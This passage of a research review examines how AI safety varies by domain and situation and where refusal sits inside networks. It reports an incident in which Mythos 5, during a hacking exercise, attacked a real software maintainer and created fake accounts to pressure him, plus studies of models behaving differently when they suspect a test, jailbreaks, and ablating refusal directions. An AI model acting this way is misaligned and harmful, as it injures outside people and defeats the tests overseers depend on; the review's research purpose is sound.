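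Bugaud's own calculation gives a much larger interaction, 23.5%, because it treats each scenario separately instead of averaging the 20 in a domain. Domain then accounts for 35.6% of the variance, differences among scenarios within a domain for 26.3%, and model for 14.6%. Some of the 23.5% is due to chance, since each model answered each request only three times. The rest suggests that models differ more on particular requests than on whole subjects.

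The wording of the requests also differs by domain. Requests about surveillance and science fraud more often asked for a "design" or a "pipeline", while those about trafficking and corruption tended to name the crime in plain legal terms. Bugaud chose the domains partly because some have dedicated criminal laws and others do not. Legal status, wording and subject therefore vary together, and the experiment can't show which of them changes the answers. Bugaud proposes to test this by rewording the requests while keeping the harm the same.

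He also repeated the test on five closed models through GitHub Copilot, a coding product that adds its own instructions and filters. Compliance was far lower, but science fraud (16.4%) and surveillance (9.4%) again had the two highest rates. The pattern across domains may have differed between two OpenAI models. GPT-5.2 complied with far fewer surveillance requests than GPT-4.1 (3.8% against 35.0%) but slightly more science fraud requests (40.4% against 35.0%). Filters removed many of GPT-5.2's answers, leaving as few as four scenarios in some domains, so the difference in science fraud could easily be chance.

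Contreras (2026) found a similar spread in a study of more models, *Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models*, which gave 20 commercial models 25 prompts in each of ten domains. The models' average safety scores ranged from 52.4% to 86.2%, while the domain averages ranged from 24.3% for privacy and impersonation to 95.7% for misinformation. The differences between models and between domains were statistically significant, but neither result shows whether the models' ranking changed from one domain to another.

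The privacy score may be low largely because of the grading standard. Contreras works for Aymara AI, whose software generated the prompts and graded the answers against a written policy. That policy forbids impersonating anyone without "explicit, verifiable consent", which a chatbot cannot check. A rule that almost every model breaks lowers the domain's average but does little to distinguish safer models from less safe ones.

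These studies therefore support domain-conditional safety in the strict sense less strongly than their large spans suggest. In the best-established reversal, Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.20 change places when the test moves from carrying out harmful tasks to resisting hidden instructions, which is a change of situation rather than subject.

### Permitted, disputed and very narrow domains

A developer can release one model as two products with different safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Anthropic offers Fable to everyone, with strong safeguards on biology and hacking, and makes Mythos available to organisations that apply for access for beneficial work in those fields. A tester who sent both products the same requests for working attack code would probably record very different rates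 of unsafe responses.

A tester can report two rates, one for how often a product breaks its developer's rules and one for how often it gives help that an outside standard forbids to that kind of user. The first rate keeps the tester from calling Mythos unsafe at hacking when it helps a hospital's security team exactly as Anthropic intended, which would be odd. If the tester reported only that rate, though, a developer could earn a perfect score by permitting everything. A gap between the two rates reflects a disagreement about policy and isn't evidence that safety training failed to reach the domain.

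Disagreement about how harmful a request is can also look like a difference between domains. Contreras treats a request to describe common jokes about gender stereotypes as one a model should decline, though he acknowledges that what one society finds harmless may offend another. Suppose P answers 60 of 100 such requests and Q answers 20. By Contreras's standard, Q is safer. By a standard that treats the descriptions as harmless, neither model has been unsafe, and P is preferable because it over-refused 40 times and Q 80 times. The ranking changes with the evaluator's standard even though the models behave the same way, so a reversal between domains is more convincing if it appears under each competing standard.

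Defining domains too narrowly makes the idea of domain-conditional safety trivial. If every prompt were its own domain, any two models that each failed where the other succeeded would count as having domain-conditional safety. Small samples can also make safety look domain-conditional when it isn't. If two identical models refuse 80% of harmful requests in each of fourteen domains, and each is tested with ten harmful prompts per domain, each will refuse more prompts than the other in at least one domain about 99.8% of the time.

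In Bugaud's labour scenarios, compliance was 0% for exploiting migrant workers and 84.4% for monitoring employees. Treating labour as a single domain hides that gap, although 84.4% is 38 answers out of 45, which suggests that the second figure comes from three scenarios. Workplace monitoring also appears among the surveillance scenarios, where compliance was 93.3%, so the choice to count it as labour or surveillance affects both averages.

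A reasonable rule is to fix the domains before seeing the results and keep a distinction only if it predicts further results. For example, a tester could write 40 new scenarios about monitoring employees and measure γ for each model on half of them. If the models that are unusually weak on that half are also unusually weak on the other half, the narrow domain describes a stable difference between models; otherwise, it describes the original prompts.

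### From answering a question to carrying out a task

The same formula works if d stands for a situation instead of a subject. For example, d can be the language used. Some models fail most often in English and others in languages with little training data. It can also be whether the model only chats or also acts as an agent. Anthropic found Opus 5.5 broadly comparable to Opus 5 in chat tests, but Opus 5.5 had the lowest refusal rate for malicious requests when the company compared its models as agents.

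Bugaud also found that the same model can recognize a harm and still assist with it. In 79% of model-scenario pairs involving surveillance, the model identified the harm when he asked for an analysis but gave harmful guidance when he asked for help. For trafficking, the figure was 4%. He calls this "hypocrisy", but a model could behave this way without intending to deceive. Training may have taught models to refuse some kinds of request more reliably than others.

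A much more serious case occurred in July 2026, when Claude Mythos 5 affected real people and organisations during a hacking exercise. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was running the exercise with some safety filters off. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, its security team discovered the problem after noticing unusual data leaving the institute's systems. In the worst incident, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. AISI (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

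In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed this episode in a simulation. During long tasks, software periodically replaces the record of a model's earlier work with a summary. They took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person who was not part of the exercise. They then either let Mythos 5 continue for up to 50 turns or asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the task.

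After about four additions, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, but it went on to attack in every run, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers also inserted a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. A test made only of questions would have recorded the model's good judgement about the attack and missed that it then attacked.

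Five of the six other models in this experiment showed a similar gap, though its size depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 and uncertain in the rest. They excluded GPT-6 Astra because its reasoning so often treated the environment as simulated.

One possible explanation is that safety training generalised well to direct questions and poorly to long, difficult tasks. Järviniemi and colleagues favour this explanation but had no access to the training data that could confirm it. They also think that Mythos 5 engaged in "motivated reasoning", favouring whatever conclusion let it continue. For example, it often took a file of instructions for AI coding assistants as a sign that the maintainer was an AI agent, although human programmers keep such files too. All the clearly invalid arguments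 they found were for the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. This is suggestive, but the researchers knew that the maintainer was real, and people spot bad arguments more easily when the conclusion is false.

They then built 100 simulated hacking exercises and ran eight models on them to see how common such attacks were. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider and, for the runs where it stopped short of that, the main reason found in its written reasoning.

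| | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for stopping |
|---|---|---|
| **Mythos 5** | 60% | Practical barriers |
| **GPT-6 Astra** | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| **Opus 4.8** | 8% | Practical barriers |
| **GPT-5.6 Sol** | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| **Opus 5** | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| **Mythos 5.1** | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| **Opus 5.5** | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
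| **GPT-5.5** | 0% | Practical barriers |

The incident was therefore not a freak event, at least for Mythos 5. But the second column is not a general safety ranking, because every scenario was a hacking exercise in which earlier attempts had failed. The reasons in the third column come from the models' own reasoning text, which may not reflect what determined their behaviour.

### When a model suspects a test

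Anthropic's models improved greatly on this test between Mythos 5 and Opus 5.5, but they also became much better at recognising it. The possibility of an alignment test (a test of whether the model behaves as intended) came up in Mythos 5's reasoning in only 2% of runs. It came up far more often with the newer Anthropic models, and when it did in the replay of the incident, Opus 5.5 generally held back. Järviniemi and colleagues can't say how much of the improvement would remain if the newer models did not recognise the test.

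Suspicion of being tested has continued to rise. Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2 in November used a judge model to rate evidence from the model's internal states, so the audit could count suspicion that the model never voiced. cheema (2026) reports in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that this suspicion had shaped a concrete choice in 43% of the transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. In its constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks the model to behave consistently whether or not it thinks it is being tested. But cheema objects that the company gives almost no estimate of the direction or size of suspicion's effect on Mythos 5.2's behaviour.

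Without that estimate, the average over a set of tests may be a poor guide to behaviour in use. Let w be the share of test runs in which a model suspects a test, and let r₁ and r₀ be its unsafe rates with and without suspicion. The test then measures

w × r₁ + (1 − w) × r₀

In real use, the model may suspect a test much less often, so the rate that matters is closer to r₀, its unsafe rate when it does not suspect one. Suppose the test finds an unsafe rate of 1%, and the model never misbehaves when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in 43% of runs (w = 43%), then r₀ is 1% ÷ 0.57, or about 1.8%, which is modestly higher than the test result. If w is 95%, r₀ is 20%. If the model always suspects a test, the tester cannot estimate r₀ from the result, however many runs they add.

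A test can also overestimate how often a model attacks people it treats as real, because the model may attack people more readily when it treats them as simulated. If it attacks in 30% of runs where it treats them as simulated and 2% of runs where it treats them as real, and the test has equal numbers of each, the test will give 16%, eight times the rate for people it treats as real. GPT-6 Astra's reasoning described its tool results as fabricated in 89% of runs, so its 32% attack rate is especially hard to interpret. Järviniemi and colleagues still recommend counting attacks on people treated as simulated as important evidence. Mythos 5 attacked a real person while describing that person as simulated, and some models also describe their surroundings as simulated in ordinary use.

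Discarding the runs in which the model suspects a test would not solve the problem, because the scenarios that arouse suspicion may be the ones with the most blatant temptations. The remaining runs would then be the easier ones, and their unsafe rate would be too low. A better experiment would hold the scenario fixed and vary only the signs that it is a test. Anthropic acknowledges in the limitations of its August risk assessment that models may suspect testing more often than it believes, and that misalignment confined to certain contexts may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects.

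### Safety as a disposition

A model that behaves well in tests and badly in use has the same weights in both. Philosophers have studied a similar problem with dispositions such as fragility. On the simplest account, a glass is fragile if it would break when struck. Mark Johnston pointed out in *How to Speak of the Colors* (1992) that a glass filled with protective packing may survive a blow and still be fragile, because the packing masks the disposition without removing it. C. B. Martin's *Dispositions and Conditionals* (1994) describes a live wire with a device that cuts off the current the moment anything touches it, so anyone who tested the wire by touching it would conclude that it was dead.

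The safeguards around Fable 5.2 stop harmful answers from reaching the user without changing the underlying model. This is good enough for most buyers, because they are buying the model with its safeguards. AISI removed some of the safeguards to find out how the models themselves would behave.

Suspicion of a test is more like Martin's device, because testing triggers it. But the device changes the wire, while suspicion doesn't change the model's weights. The model always has two tendencies, to hold back when it suspects a test and to go ahead when it doesn't. (A backdoor, which someone trains into a model so that it misbehaves only when given a hidden signal, has the same structure.) One person could call such a model unsafe with its danger masked, and another could call it safe except in certain conditions, without disagreeing about anything it does. Stating the conditions is therefore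 more useful than arguing over the label.

Safety could still be a single number if dispositions have degrees. David Manley and Ryan Wasserman proposed in *On Linking Dispositions and Conditionals* (2008) that an object has a disposition if it would respond in the relevant way in a suitable proportion of the relevant cases. One glass is more fragile than another if it would break in more of those cases. By analogy, a model's degree of unsafety could be the share of possible situations in which it would act unsafely. That share is a single number, but someone has to decide which situations to include and how to weight them. If hacking tasks were a tenth of the total, a model that failed in all of them and nowhere else would have the same share as a model that failed in one in ten conversations regardless of subject, but the two would need quite different precautions.

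A disposition to cause harm also differs from the capability to cause it. Jacqueline Harding and Nathaniel Sharadin argue in *What Is It for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (2024) that a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it tried. Testers therefore can't infer incapability from a refusal or unwillingness from a failed attempt. AISI considers tests of what a model will do much harder than tests of what it can do. One success shows that a model can sometimes do a task, but no number of runs without an attack shows that it would never attack. Zero attacks in 100 independent scenarios are compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, even if the scenarios perfectly resemble real situations.

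Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 both had an attack rate of 0% in the simulated exercises. GPT-5.5's reasoning mostly cited practical barriers, such as not being able to open an account, while Opus 5.5's mostly cited harm or the limits of the task. If those reasons are what stopped the models, removing the barriers would raise GPT-5.5's attack rate and leave Opus 5.5's near zero. Hiding the signs of a test might instead raise Opus 5.5's rate and leave GPT-5.5's near zero.

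## What it means for safety to be located in part of a network

The reasoning a model writes may not be what made it hold back, so researchers also look for the cause inside the network. Several groups have reported finding it in a small set of neurons, weights, layers or attention heads. A neuron is a unit that outputs a single number. An attention head carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a model with seven or eight billion weights has roughly a thousand attention heads. Whether these groups are right depends partly on what they mean by "located", which varies between groups.

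### Five tests of a claim about location

A claim that refusal is located in some part of a network can imply up to five things, each with its own test:

1. Readability: the part's activity reveals whether a request is harmful.
2. Necessity: without the part, the model no longer refuses.
3. Sufficiency: activating the part makes the model refuse, even if the request is harmless.
4. Selectivity: these interventions leave other abilities intact.
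5. Uniqueness: no other part would do as well.

Some researchers define sufficiency more strictly. In *Bigram Subnetworks* (2025), a part is sufficient if it produces the behaviour without the rest of the network. A refusal mechanism could hardly pass that test, because a model has to understand a request to recognise it as harmful, and understanding it requires much of the network.

A part can pass some of the tests and fail others. Suppose a circuit has four units, each either on or off. Units A, B and C turn on when a request is harmful, and unit D is always on. The circuit refuses if A or B is on, and answers if both are off. C has no effect on the output, and if D were switched off, the circuit would produce gibberish.

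| | Readable | Necessary | Sufficient | Selective | Unique |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| **C** | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
| **D** | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| **A and B together** | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A researcher who removed one unit at a time would mistake D for the safety unit. Removing A or B alone changes nothing, because the other still triggers the refusal. Only removing D ends refusals, but D's role is more to keep the circuit running than to trigger refusals.

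*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) argues that redundancy of this kind is very common in neural networks, so methods based on ablation probably miss many components that matter. *Representation in large language models* (2025) mentions one reason for the redundancy, dropout, a training technique that switches off units at random so that the network can't rely too heavily on any one of them. To find A and B, a researcher has to remove them together, but the number of possible sets doubles with every extra unit, and a real layer has thousands of neurons.

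### The same mistakes in real networks

In a small group of neurons, every subset can be tested. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, tested all 4,096 subsets of groups of twelve neurons in small models. In one experiment, setting twelve chosen neurons to zero cut a model's preference for the right answer to questions about capital cities by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. Like unit D, the twelve neurons supplied something the answer depended on without carrying its content. Their activations were nearly the same for every question, and replacing them with the values from a question about a different capital barely changed the model's preference.

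*Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) makes a similar objection to an earlier claim about a "core linguistic region". Setting units to zero can do damage unrelated to their normal role, and the researchers who made the claim had not checked that doing so damaged language more than other abilities.

Yavuz also found real counterparts of A and B. The models in this experiment answered two-step riddles, such as one about *The Lion King* whose answer is the villain, Scar. Copying the activations of twelve neurons from a simpler question, whose answer is the hero, Simba, often made a model prefer Simba. In 17 of the 28 cases where copying all twelve switched the preference, copying either of two non-overlapping subsets was also enough. This happened more often when the model had been unsure of its answer, though Yavuz chose the threshold for "unsure"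 after seeing some of the results.

Attention heads can pass the readability and necessity tests and still fail a controlled test of sufficiency. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, studied five heads in Qwen2.5-7B whose removal damaged arithmetic with clock times far more than other tasks. Quirke repaired 82% of the damage by restoring the leading head's normal activation before the answer began, then copied that head's activation from a prompt that asked for addition into one that asked for subtraction. This raised the log-probability of the addition answer by 1.21, but a control activation from a prompt with no change of operation raised it by 1.34. The head seems to carry general context that the model needs, rather than an instruction to add. Quirke doesn't rule out that such an instruction exists in a part of the model the experiments didn't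 cover.

None of these experiments concerned safety, but they show why comparing part of a network with random neurons, the usual control in safety research, isn't enough to establish what that part does.

### Neurons, weights and layers

Most well-known claims about where safety is located date from 2024 and 2025. In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (2024), Boyi Wei and colleagues found a sparse set of weights whose removal weakened safety. Shen Li and colleagues identified a few consecutive middle layers in *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* (2025), and Yiran Zhao and colleagues identified neurons in *Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron* (2025). If safety were located in one of these parts, a developer could protect the model by freezing that part during fine-tuning. Li's and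 Zhao's groups reported that freezing worked, but Wei's group found that it didn't.

Later work has added to the evidence that some neurons are necessary for safety. *Who Transfers Safety?* (2026) reports that removing the safety neurons identified in each language made attacks on a model succeed far more often, while removing random neurons made little difference. Models also tended to be less safe in languages where they had fewer of these neurons.

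*Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing* (Liang, Wang and Wang, 2026) came closer to testing sufficiency. When the researchers amplified neurons that responded differently to harmful and harmless requests in English, models gave fewer harmful answers in other languages too, though the benefit varied a lot. The safety neurons of widely used languages overlapped more with one another than with those of languages with little training data. Liang and colleagues think this difference in overlap explains the uneven benefit. It would also help explain why safety in English is a poor guide to safety in Bengali or Swahili.

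If part of a network contains a model's safety, researchers should find the same part whichever harmful requests they use in the search. Li, Su and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* by running published search methods on ten datasets of harmful requests. They measured overlap as the number of components found with all ten datasets, divided by the number found with at least one. They then repeated the calculation without the components that the same method also rated as important for harmless requests.

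| | Overlap across ten datasets | Overlap without generally useful components |
|---|---|---|
| **Individual weights** | 0.28–0.72 | 0.15–0.37 |
| **Neurons** | 0.48–0.62 | 0.14–0.19 |
| **Weights in a small add-on trained for safety** | 0.01–0.45 | 0.001–0.09 |

Li and colleagues conclude that current methods don't find a stable safety region. The left-hand column is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because overlap across ten sets can be low even when the sets share most of their components. If ten regions had 90% of their components in common and the remaining 10% never coincided, their overlap would be only 0.9 / (0.9 + 10 × 0.1), or 0.47. Regions chosen at random would have an overlap close to zero. So the methods usually do find something stable, but the right-hand column suggests that much of it supports the model's general abilities.

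Low overlap also doesn't prove that the mechanisms differ. In the imagined circuit, a method that picked out A with one dataset and B with another would show no overlap, even though both units do the same job.

The claim about layers replicated less well. Li and colleagues confirmed that activations for harmful and harmless requests begin to diverge in a consistent range of layers, so the claim passes the readability test. But they could not reproduce the over-refusal experiment meant to show which layers control safety.

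Regions found using only one kind of harmful request are more direct evidence on whether safety differs by domain. When the regions consisted of individual weights, they overlapped more for kinds of request that were closer in meaning, with correlations between 0.51 and 0.77. The correlations were only 0.12 to 0.28 for regions of neurons. The result for weights could mean that models have partly separate mechanisms for subjects such as drugs and cybercrime, or that the method picked up the vocabulary of each subject.

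### Attention heads and the effect of training

Zhenhong Zhou and colleagues reported in *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety* (2025) that removing a single attention head multiplied the rate of harmful answers by 16. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads*, also found that safety in four models depended heavily on a small share of heads. But Zhou's group found these heads mainly in early layers, while Huang's found them in the middle and later layers.

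Huang and colleagues ranked the heads by how strongly each contributed to a direction associated with refusal, then removed the highest-ranked ones. The rate of harmful answers rose substantially, so the heads are in some sense necessary for safety. It is less clear that they affect only safety, because as the researchers removed more heads from one model, up to 46% of its answers were confused replies that began by apologising for not understanding the question. A judge would count these replies as harmless, although the model hasn't detected any harm.

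The researchers then tried to spread safety across more attention heads. They trained the models further on refusing harmful requests while switching off heads at random, so that refusal could not depend on only a small group of them. They also trained on ordinary requests with every head switched on, to preserve other abilities. Afterwards, removing the most important heads raised the rate of harmful answers much more gradually, and the success rate of automated attacks fell from 38–100% to 0–21%.

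Scores on seven tests of general ability changed by at most about 3 percentage points, and over-refusal changed by less than 3. The main comparison is with the original models, which had neither heads switched off nor extra training on refusals, so some of the gain in safety may have come from the training.

Safety doesn't have to be concentrated in a few attention heads. The four models kept nearly the same abilities when their safety depended on many more heads. But all four started with their safety concentrated, so ordinary training seems to favour it.

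Safety might be spread over most of a model's attention heads and still be localised in one direction in activation space, because hundreds of heads can all push activations along the same direction. Researchers therefore need to specify which kind of part they mean when they make a claim about where safety is located.

### The search for a safety subspace

Several proposed defences assume that safety is located in a subspace of the weights, which is the set of all combinations of a limited number of directions in which the weights can change. If safety training changed the weights along distinct directions, a developer could preserve safety by preventing later fine-tuning from using those directions. In *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption on five open models from the Llama and Qwen families, each with 1 billion to 7 billion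 weights.

For each model, they subtracted the weights before alignment training from the weights after it. They then used singular value decomposition, which breaks a matrix into directions ordered by size, to find the largest changes. The top directions formed the candidate safety subspace. They also trained versions of the models only on safe answers and built a second candidate from those, in case ordinary alignment training mixed safety with other lessons.

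Next they fine-tuned the aligned models on either mathematics problems or harmful answers. They split the resulting change in the weights, Δ, into two parts:

Δ = PΔ + (I − P)Δ

Here PΔ is the part of Δ inside the subspace and (I − P)Δ is the part outside it. In the two-dimensional example from the first section, the vector (2, 1) has a component of length 2 along the direction (0.6, 0.8). The vector's squared length is 5 and the component's is 4, so the part inside the subspace accounts for 80% of what the researchers call the vector's energy.

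If the subspace were specific to safety, it should contain a larger share of the energy of harmful fine-tuning than of mathematical fine-tuning. Ponkshe and colleagues found no such difference. For both kinds of fine-tuning, the share grew in line with the number of directions in the subspace. It was also the same for two control subspaces, one made of directions chosen at random from the alignment change and the other of directions from a random matrix.

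The subspaces did differ in how much the model learned from the part of the fine-tuning update inside them. The table, based on the published scores, shows the share of fine-tuning's full effect that remained when the researchers kept only that part, for subspaces made up of a quarter of the directions. For example, harmful fine-tuning raised Llama 2's harmfulness score from 1.74 to 3.41 on a scale from 1 to 5. The part in the top directions raised it to 2.34, which is 36% of the full increase.

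| | Mathematics, top directions | Mathematics, random directions | Harmful answers, top directions | Harmful answers, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama 3.2 1B** | 35% | 13% | 39% | 24% |
| **Qwen2.5 1.5B** | 43% | 21% | 46% | 20% |
| **Qwen2.5 3B** | 27% | 18% | 35% | 12% |
| **Qwen2.5 7B** | 0% | 14% | 32% | 17% |
| **Llama 2 7B** | 40% | 30% | 36% | 10% |

Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that the top directions amplify useful and harmful learning alike, because a change along them has a large effect on behaviour whatever the fine-tuning teaches. The results for the two smallest models fit this conclusion well. In the other three, the top directions had a clearly larger advantage for harmful learning than for useful learning, so they may be partly specific to safety. The figures for mathematics are rough, because a change of one percentage point in accuracy shifts them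 by 4 to 14 points. In Qwen2.5 7B, the top directions did show a small advantage for mathematics when the researchers kept more of them.

Three further experiments point the same way. In the first, the researchers fine-tuned on a mix of one-fifth harmful data and four-fifths mathematics, then removed the part of the weight change inside the subspace. This reduced skill at mathematics as well as harmfulness, so it didn't work as a way to filter out the harm. In the second, they compared the main directions of different weight changes. Mathematical and harmful fine-tuning overlapped most. If safety had its own subspace, the greatest overlap should have been between alignment and harmful fine-tuning, which push a model's safety in opposite directions. In the third, they compared activations. Those from two sets of harmful prompts didn't always overlap more with each other than with those from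 mathematics problems.

The researchers also tried a different method of safety training on one model, and the results held. No single layer that they examined separated safety from other learning. In two models, they also checked that their interventions hadn't damaged general knowledge or made the models refuse harmless requests.

This is good evidence that safety doesn't occupy a separable linear subspace, at least not one that developers could find from the largest weight changes made by alignment or safety training. A defence that blocks fine-tuning along the directions of those changes will block useful learning too. Safety could still depend on directions in which the weights changed only slightly, or on a non-linear structure, which the researchers didn't look for.

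Ponkshe and colleagues say the study's results are also compatible with a single direction in a finished model's activations controlling one behaviour, such as refusal. Their measure of overlap could easily miss such a direction. If harmful and harmless prompts each occupied 100 dimensions and shared 99 of them, the overlap would be 0.99, yet the one remaining dimension might be enough to tell them apart.

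### Finding a part and changing it

Researchers often support the claim that a behaviour is located in part of a network by editing that part and showing that the behaviour changes as expected. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) tests how strong this evidence is. It follows an earlier study that located truthfulness in 16 of a model's 1,024 attention heads. That study's edits worked far better on those 16 heads than on random ones, which seemed to confirm the location.

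Wang and Veitch then trained an edit for each set of heads to find the best result that editing those heads could achieve. The 16 located heads were now sufficient, since editing them worked about as well as fine-tuning the whole model, but they were not unique, since random sets of 16 often did just as well. Wang and Veitch also tried 24 heads one at a time, and 5 of them did just as well, although none of the five had looked promising when they searched the heads' activations for truthfulness.

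A trained edit can add information that was not there before, so its success shows only that the rest of the network responds to whatever the researcher puts in that place. Ablation avoids this problem because it adds nothing, but researchers can still mistake a part that the mechanism depends on for the mechanism itself.

An older study, *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023), found the same gap between location and control for 652 facts that GPT-J, an early open model, could recall. To locate a fact such as the Space Needle's being in Seattle, the researchers scrambled the words "Space Needle", restored the network's normal activity a few layers at a time, and measured how far the right answer recovered. They then edited the model to give a false answer. Edits generally worked no better in the layers where the fact seemed to be stored. The correlation between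 how far restoring a layer recovered the answer and how well editing that layer worked was slightly negative (−0.13) at the layer people usually edited, and close to zero in most others. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in how well an edit worked, and adding the fact's apparent location raised this to only 94.8%.

This means a developer who wants to strengthen refusals may not need to know where in the network they come from. A successful repair is also weak evidence of where the fault was.

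An intervention may also produce the right behaviour by changing the wrong concept. A method that has found a model's concept of harm should work on harmful requests however people phrase them. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Representation Intervention Really Identify Desired Concepts and Elicit Alignment?*, found that two methods of editing internal states left models vulnerable to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around their safeguards. When the researchers first trained the models to name any harmful concept in a request before answering, the edited models resisted jailbreaks much better, including unfamiliar ones. As with the attention heads, training seems to partly determine how easily an intervention can isolate safety.

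Yang and colleagues also state a theorem that no transformation can completely remove a non-linear concept while preserving any useful information. As stated, it can't be right. Suppose one number in an activation encodes whether a request is harmful, and a second, independent number encodes its length. Setting the first to a constant removes all information about harm and leaves the length unchanged. Their experiments support the claim that harm is hard to separate in practice better than the theorem does.

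### Side effects of steering

The selectivity test is the one that matters most to someone who wants to steer a model in practice. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringSafety*, applied five steering methods to three small models. They steered for one of three things (harmful compliance, hallucination or bias) and measured what happened to the rest of seven areas, covered by 17 datasets. They summarised the side effects as

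entanglement = √(mean of the squared changes in the scores that the researcher did not intend to change)

If three such scores stay the same and a fourth moves by 20 points, the entanglement is √(400/4), or 10 points. Squaring gives large changes more weight and prevents improvements from cancelling losses.

Reasoning hardly changed, with average entanglement below 2% in every case. Social behaviours, such as flattering users or trying to keep them talking, changed most, deteriorating by 76% in the worst case. Political views and moral judgement were also sensitive to steering. Steering against one type of hallucination made Gemma-2-2B agree more often with left-leaning statements and Llama-3.1-8B with right-leaning ones.

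Siu and colleagues also tried conditional steering, which changes the activations only when a prompt appears to call for it. This generally kept the intended effect and reduced the side effects, but didn't eliminate them. Even conditional steering against hallucination made Llama more willing to answer harmful requests and more openly biased.

When the researchers steered models towards answering harmful requests, Llama also became much more biased and did worse on moral questions, but Qwen-2.5-7B hardly changed on either. This suggests that a single mechanism does not necessarily control all these behaviours.

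It is hard to tell how much of the entanglement comes from the models and how much from the methods. In Llama, two methods reduced the same type of hallucination, but one also reduced a second type while the other made it worse. At least some side effects therefore come from the direction a method finds, and a better-chosen direction might avoid them.

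## Whether refusal is one direction or several

The best-known direction in safety research controls refusal. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 billion to 72 billion weights. In each model, they found a direction that separated harmful from harmless instructions on average. Removing it made the model answer harmful requests that it normally refused, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones. With the direction added, Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous.

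Removing the direction hardly changed the models' scores on tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. But scores on TruthfulQA fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points in the largest model of each family, perhaps because some of the test's questions concern conspiracies and stereotypes, which are close to subjects that models refuse to discuss.

The tests in the previous section indicate that the direction is necessary, sufficient and fairly selective. The paper's title also suggests that it is unique, but the experiments did not test this. Finding one direction that controls refusal doesn't rule out others. Arditi and colleagues describe their work as closer to an existence proof than a careful study of how best to find the direction. They also leave open what it represents, which might be harm or danger rather than refusal itself.

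### Many directions with the same effect

In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched for other directions that control refusal, using optimisation instead of averaging activations. They looked for directions that could either increase or reduce refusal while leaving answers to harmless requests nearly unchanged. In models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, they found cones of such directions with up to five dimensions.

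A cone contains every weighted sum of a few basic directions with no negative weights. For example, the cone of (1, 0) and (0, 1) is the quarter of the plane between them. The basic directions in the experiment were at right angles to one another. The researchers drew 256 directions at random from each cone and found that these generally controlled refusal too, though less reliably in cones with more dimensions.

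A single mechanism can produce a cone. Suppose refusal depended only on an activation's component along one direction, r, and five directions at right angles to one another each had a cosine of 1/√5, or about 0.45, with r. Adding any of the five to the activation would move it about 45% as far towards refusal as adding r would. Any positive mixture of the five, scaled to the same length, would move it at least that far. Steering would therefore reveal a five-dimensional cone.

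Ablation is a better test. If r alone controlled refusal, removing one of the five directions would take away only 0.45², or 20%, of the component along r, so the model would probably still refuse. In the experiments, removing one direction from a cone was often enough to stop refusals. This is hard to explain with r alone, unless refusal needs nearly the full component.

Directions at right angles can also depend on each other. Suppose an activation has two coordinates, (a, b), and the next layer adds a to b whenever a is positive. If the activation starts at (2, 1), b becomes 3. If a researcher first sets a to zero, b stays at 1, so removing one coordinate has weakened the other. Wollschläger and colleagues found the same effect in real models. Removing either the original refusal direction or a second one at right angles to it also weakened the other in later layers.

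They therefore looked for directions that passed a stricter test, which they call representational independence. Two directions pass if removing either one leaves the activations' cosine similarity with the other unchanged at every layer. Several refusal directions came close to passing, and each affected refusal more than random directions did, though each new direction had a smaller effect than the last. In Gemma 2 2B, removing several of these directions together had a larger effect than removing one, but removing several versions of the original direction, taken from different layers, did not increase the effect.

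This is the best evidence that refusal has more than one cause inside a model. But Wang and Veitch found that trained edits can work in places where the network does not normally control the behaviour, and this evidence has the same weakness. Wollschläger and colleagues partly answer this by showing that text in a prompt can weaken one of the new directions, so ordinary input can affect it. They also acknowledge that every search used the same sample answers as targets, which may have kept them from finding more distinct mechanisms.

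### One main direction and several that feed it

In *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied what changes inside a model when it learns to refuse. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to refuse jailbreaks, compared its activations before and after, and split the change into perpendicular directions, ordered by size.

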